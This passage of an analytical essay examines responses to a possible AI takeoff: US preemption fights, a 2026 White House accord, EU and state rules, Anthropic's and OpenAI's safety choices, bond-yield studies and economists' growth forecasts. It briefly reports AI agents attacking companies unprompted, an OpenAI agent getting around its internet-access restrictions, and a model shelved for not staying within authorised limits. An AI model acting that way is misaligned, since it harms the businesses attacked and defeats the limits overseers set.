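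In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold over three years, though nobody knows whether it will. The technology industry's representative on the same panel answered that conflicting state rules are hard to follow, especially for small businesses. Both objections are reasonable, and there is no federal rule while politicians try to settle them.

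Elections give politicians another reason to delay. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Members of the House face voters every two years. If they slow AI, investors and companies bear the cost at once, while any benefit may come after those members have left office. Voters also wouldn't see a disaster that the slowdown had prevented.

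The same obstacles stop governments from passing bad laws in a panic, which helps when a warning is false. They do more harm if the danger is real and arrives quickly.

### Washington from September to December 2026

In mid-September, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies should control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended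 but did not sign.

The signatories accepted in writing that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, so a company can choose its own auditor and still keep its promise. The government, at least, intended this. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

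On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The government now uses the term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so an official who speaks of superintelligence may not believe any part of the forecast about takeoff.

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton also has to prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. A month later, the Justice Department announced its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just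 launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. All of these might misuse AI, but in the summer's break-ins, AI agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government also announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Such talks could eventually raise *r* in the formula above more than any domestic law, because each country cites the other as a reason not to slow down. But neither government had agreed to limit its own AI.

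Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Some of their proposals directly target a takeoff. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna plans another that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act is milder, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company used only internally.

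None of these bills had become law by 4 December, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. One analyst advised Democrats to fit their proposals to the White House's March framework, which dealt with children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education. That might produce a law sooner, but none of those subjects covers the loss of control over AI. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

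### Rules that bind

Some governments outside Washington have gone beyond statements and imposed duties on companies.

| Place | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| European Union | Makers and users of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices must meet safety and oversight standards | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
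| California | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 |
| Illinois | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring | January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and can require it to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is probably far less than a leading company would lose by delaying a model. In terms of the formula, a fine has to be large to change what a company has to gain by acting, because a small one mainly adds to the embarrassment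 of breaking the law.

Binding duties can be delayed as well as voluntary ones. The European Union planned to apply its first group of rules for high-risk AI in August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponed rules mostly concern AI in hiring, schools, policing and products, so the delay matters less for a takeoff than it may seem.

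Whether a law covers unreleased AI matters for a takeoff, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. The European rules mainly apply to models that companies put on the market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives officials some warning but no power to stop the work. The Illinois law addresses a different problem, but it shows that a legislature can regulate AI without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

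### What the companies did

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, it would not pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had not necessarily become less worried. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press. With *p* at 25% and the other numbers from the example, the expected gain from acting alone is 7.5, more than the cost of 5. To justify carrying on, Anthropic would have to think that a pause costs more or removes less of the danger than the example assumes. It might even think that pausing alone would make things worse, by letting a less careful company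 take the lead. But any company can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody stops. Under the old promise, competitors and governments also knew in advance that at least one company would stop, which they can't know under the new one.

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier," published in September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies accepted the least demanding measure on their own and made the more demanding ones depend on agreement. An executive who sincerely feared a takeoff would have reason to do this, but so would one who wanted credit for caution while giving up little. Sincere fear would be a more convincing explanation if the evaluators could publish unwelcome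 findings or delay a release.

OpenAI did more on its own. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

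These decisions slowed OpenAI in its race with Anthropic and Google, so they are better evidence of concern than an essay or a signature. They also show that a company will sometimes act alone despite competition. The formula offers a possible explanation. If an OpenAI model breaks into a customer's computers, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and loses the customer. It can prevent nearly all of this by holding the model back, so *r* is close to 100% for this danger. For the danger that some company somewhere builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, *r* is much lower. OpenAI's pauses are therefore strong evidence that it believed its models had a serious fault, but weaker evidence of what it believed about a takeoff or what it would give up to prevent one.

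### What interest rates should reveal

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so market prices might show what people believe about AI better than their words do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are the best place to look. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die before then also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so interest rates have to rise to attract lenders.

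A standard formula makes this more precise. Leaving out uncertainty, the real interest rate is roughly

*ρ* + *m* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *m* is zero, *g* is 1% and *γ* is 2, the interest rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 10% a year instead, the rate would rise to 21%. If they still expected 1% growth but also a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would rise to 8%.

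Chow and colleagues argued that expecting transformative AI would raise long-term real interest rates. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. However, uncertainty about AI can also lower rates, because people who don't know whether it will make them rich or unemployed may save more.

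### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether AI news affects interest rates by looking at US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds over AI companies' shares, since share prices can rise merely because investors expect those companies to make more profit. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures, so it serves as a long-term interest rate.

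Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases into two groups using forecasts from the website Metaculus. Forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. Investors therefore seemed to react to faster AI progress, but Chow and colleagues' argument suggests that yields should have risen.

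The result is not very secure. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with random dates from the same years, and corrected for having tested many bonds. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.039). With 30 days on either side, the chance rose to 13%. More than half of the release dates were in 2025, when companies released models so often that the periods overlapped.

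If the formula above is right and *γ* is 2, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd for investors to expect less growth because AI was improving faster. They might have taken each uneventful release as a sign that extinction was less likely, but the bond data are not enough to test this.

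Other economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca that distinguishes between kinds of household. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi also mention that wealthy people might save much of their gains from AI in bonds, or that AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

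The result also depends on which models are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, to the "closed" ones that companies keep on their own computers. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, and the average effect of all 47 was close to zero. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if the difference is real, investors may be reacting more to who will profit from AI than to how fast it improves. Andrews and Farboodi also found a difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, but Björkegren found no meaningful one.

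Low interest rates are therefore poor evidence that investors reject the idea of a takeoff. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that investors pay attention to AI progress, but if Maresca is right, a low rate could mean either that they expect a takeoff soon or that they expect none.

### Economists who expect better AI and ordinary growth

Economists' forecasts are easier to interpret than bond yields. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They estimated the chance that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

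Even the moderate scenario includes large advances, such as AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, matches their current cost and reliability, and can finish years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the economy would grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%.

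| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

*Median forecasts of yearly growth in American economic output.*

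The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is less cautious than it looks, because it may already include about half a point for AI. Most official and private forecasters expected only 1.9% to 2.1% for the same years, because the population is ageing and immigration has fallen. The 2.5% forecast also fits the economists' other answers. If there is a 14% chance of 3.3% growth, growth of about 2.4% in the remaining cases gives an average of 2.5%.

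Growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s is harder to explain, because machines would have surpassed people at most tasks some fifteen years earlier. The reason economists gave most often was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity did in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy and chips, and some thought mass unemployment or unrest could reduce growth in the rapid scenario.

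The work that AI does not do could also limit economic growth, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose AI makes 40% of the economy's work free over twenty years, while the other 60% costs as much as before and people still need both kinds in the same proportions. Output can then rise by at most two-thirds (1/0.6 = 1.67), which adds about 2.6 percentage points to yearly growth. If AI makes 90% of the work free, output can rise tenfold, which adds about 12 points. The rapid scenario sounds closer to the second case, but the economists forecast growth of 3.5% for it, only one point above their overall forecast. They must expect either that companies and governments will leave most of AI's abilities unused for a very long time, or that a few tasks AI cannot do will greatly limit growth.

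Either view is possible. The survey told participants that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, so the forecast is consistent if these obstacles are strong enough. But the comparison with electricity may not hold in this scenario, because AI that surpasses most people at research and management might help remove the obstacles to its own use, whereas electricity could not redesign the factories that used it. The economists were also far from certain. Under rapid progress, their median range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

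Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence that AI is improving quickly might therefore do little to change their forecasts or the policies they recommend. Of the economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining is reasonable if growth stays near 2.5%, but it would help much less if AI soon learned the new jobs too.
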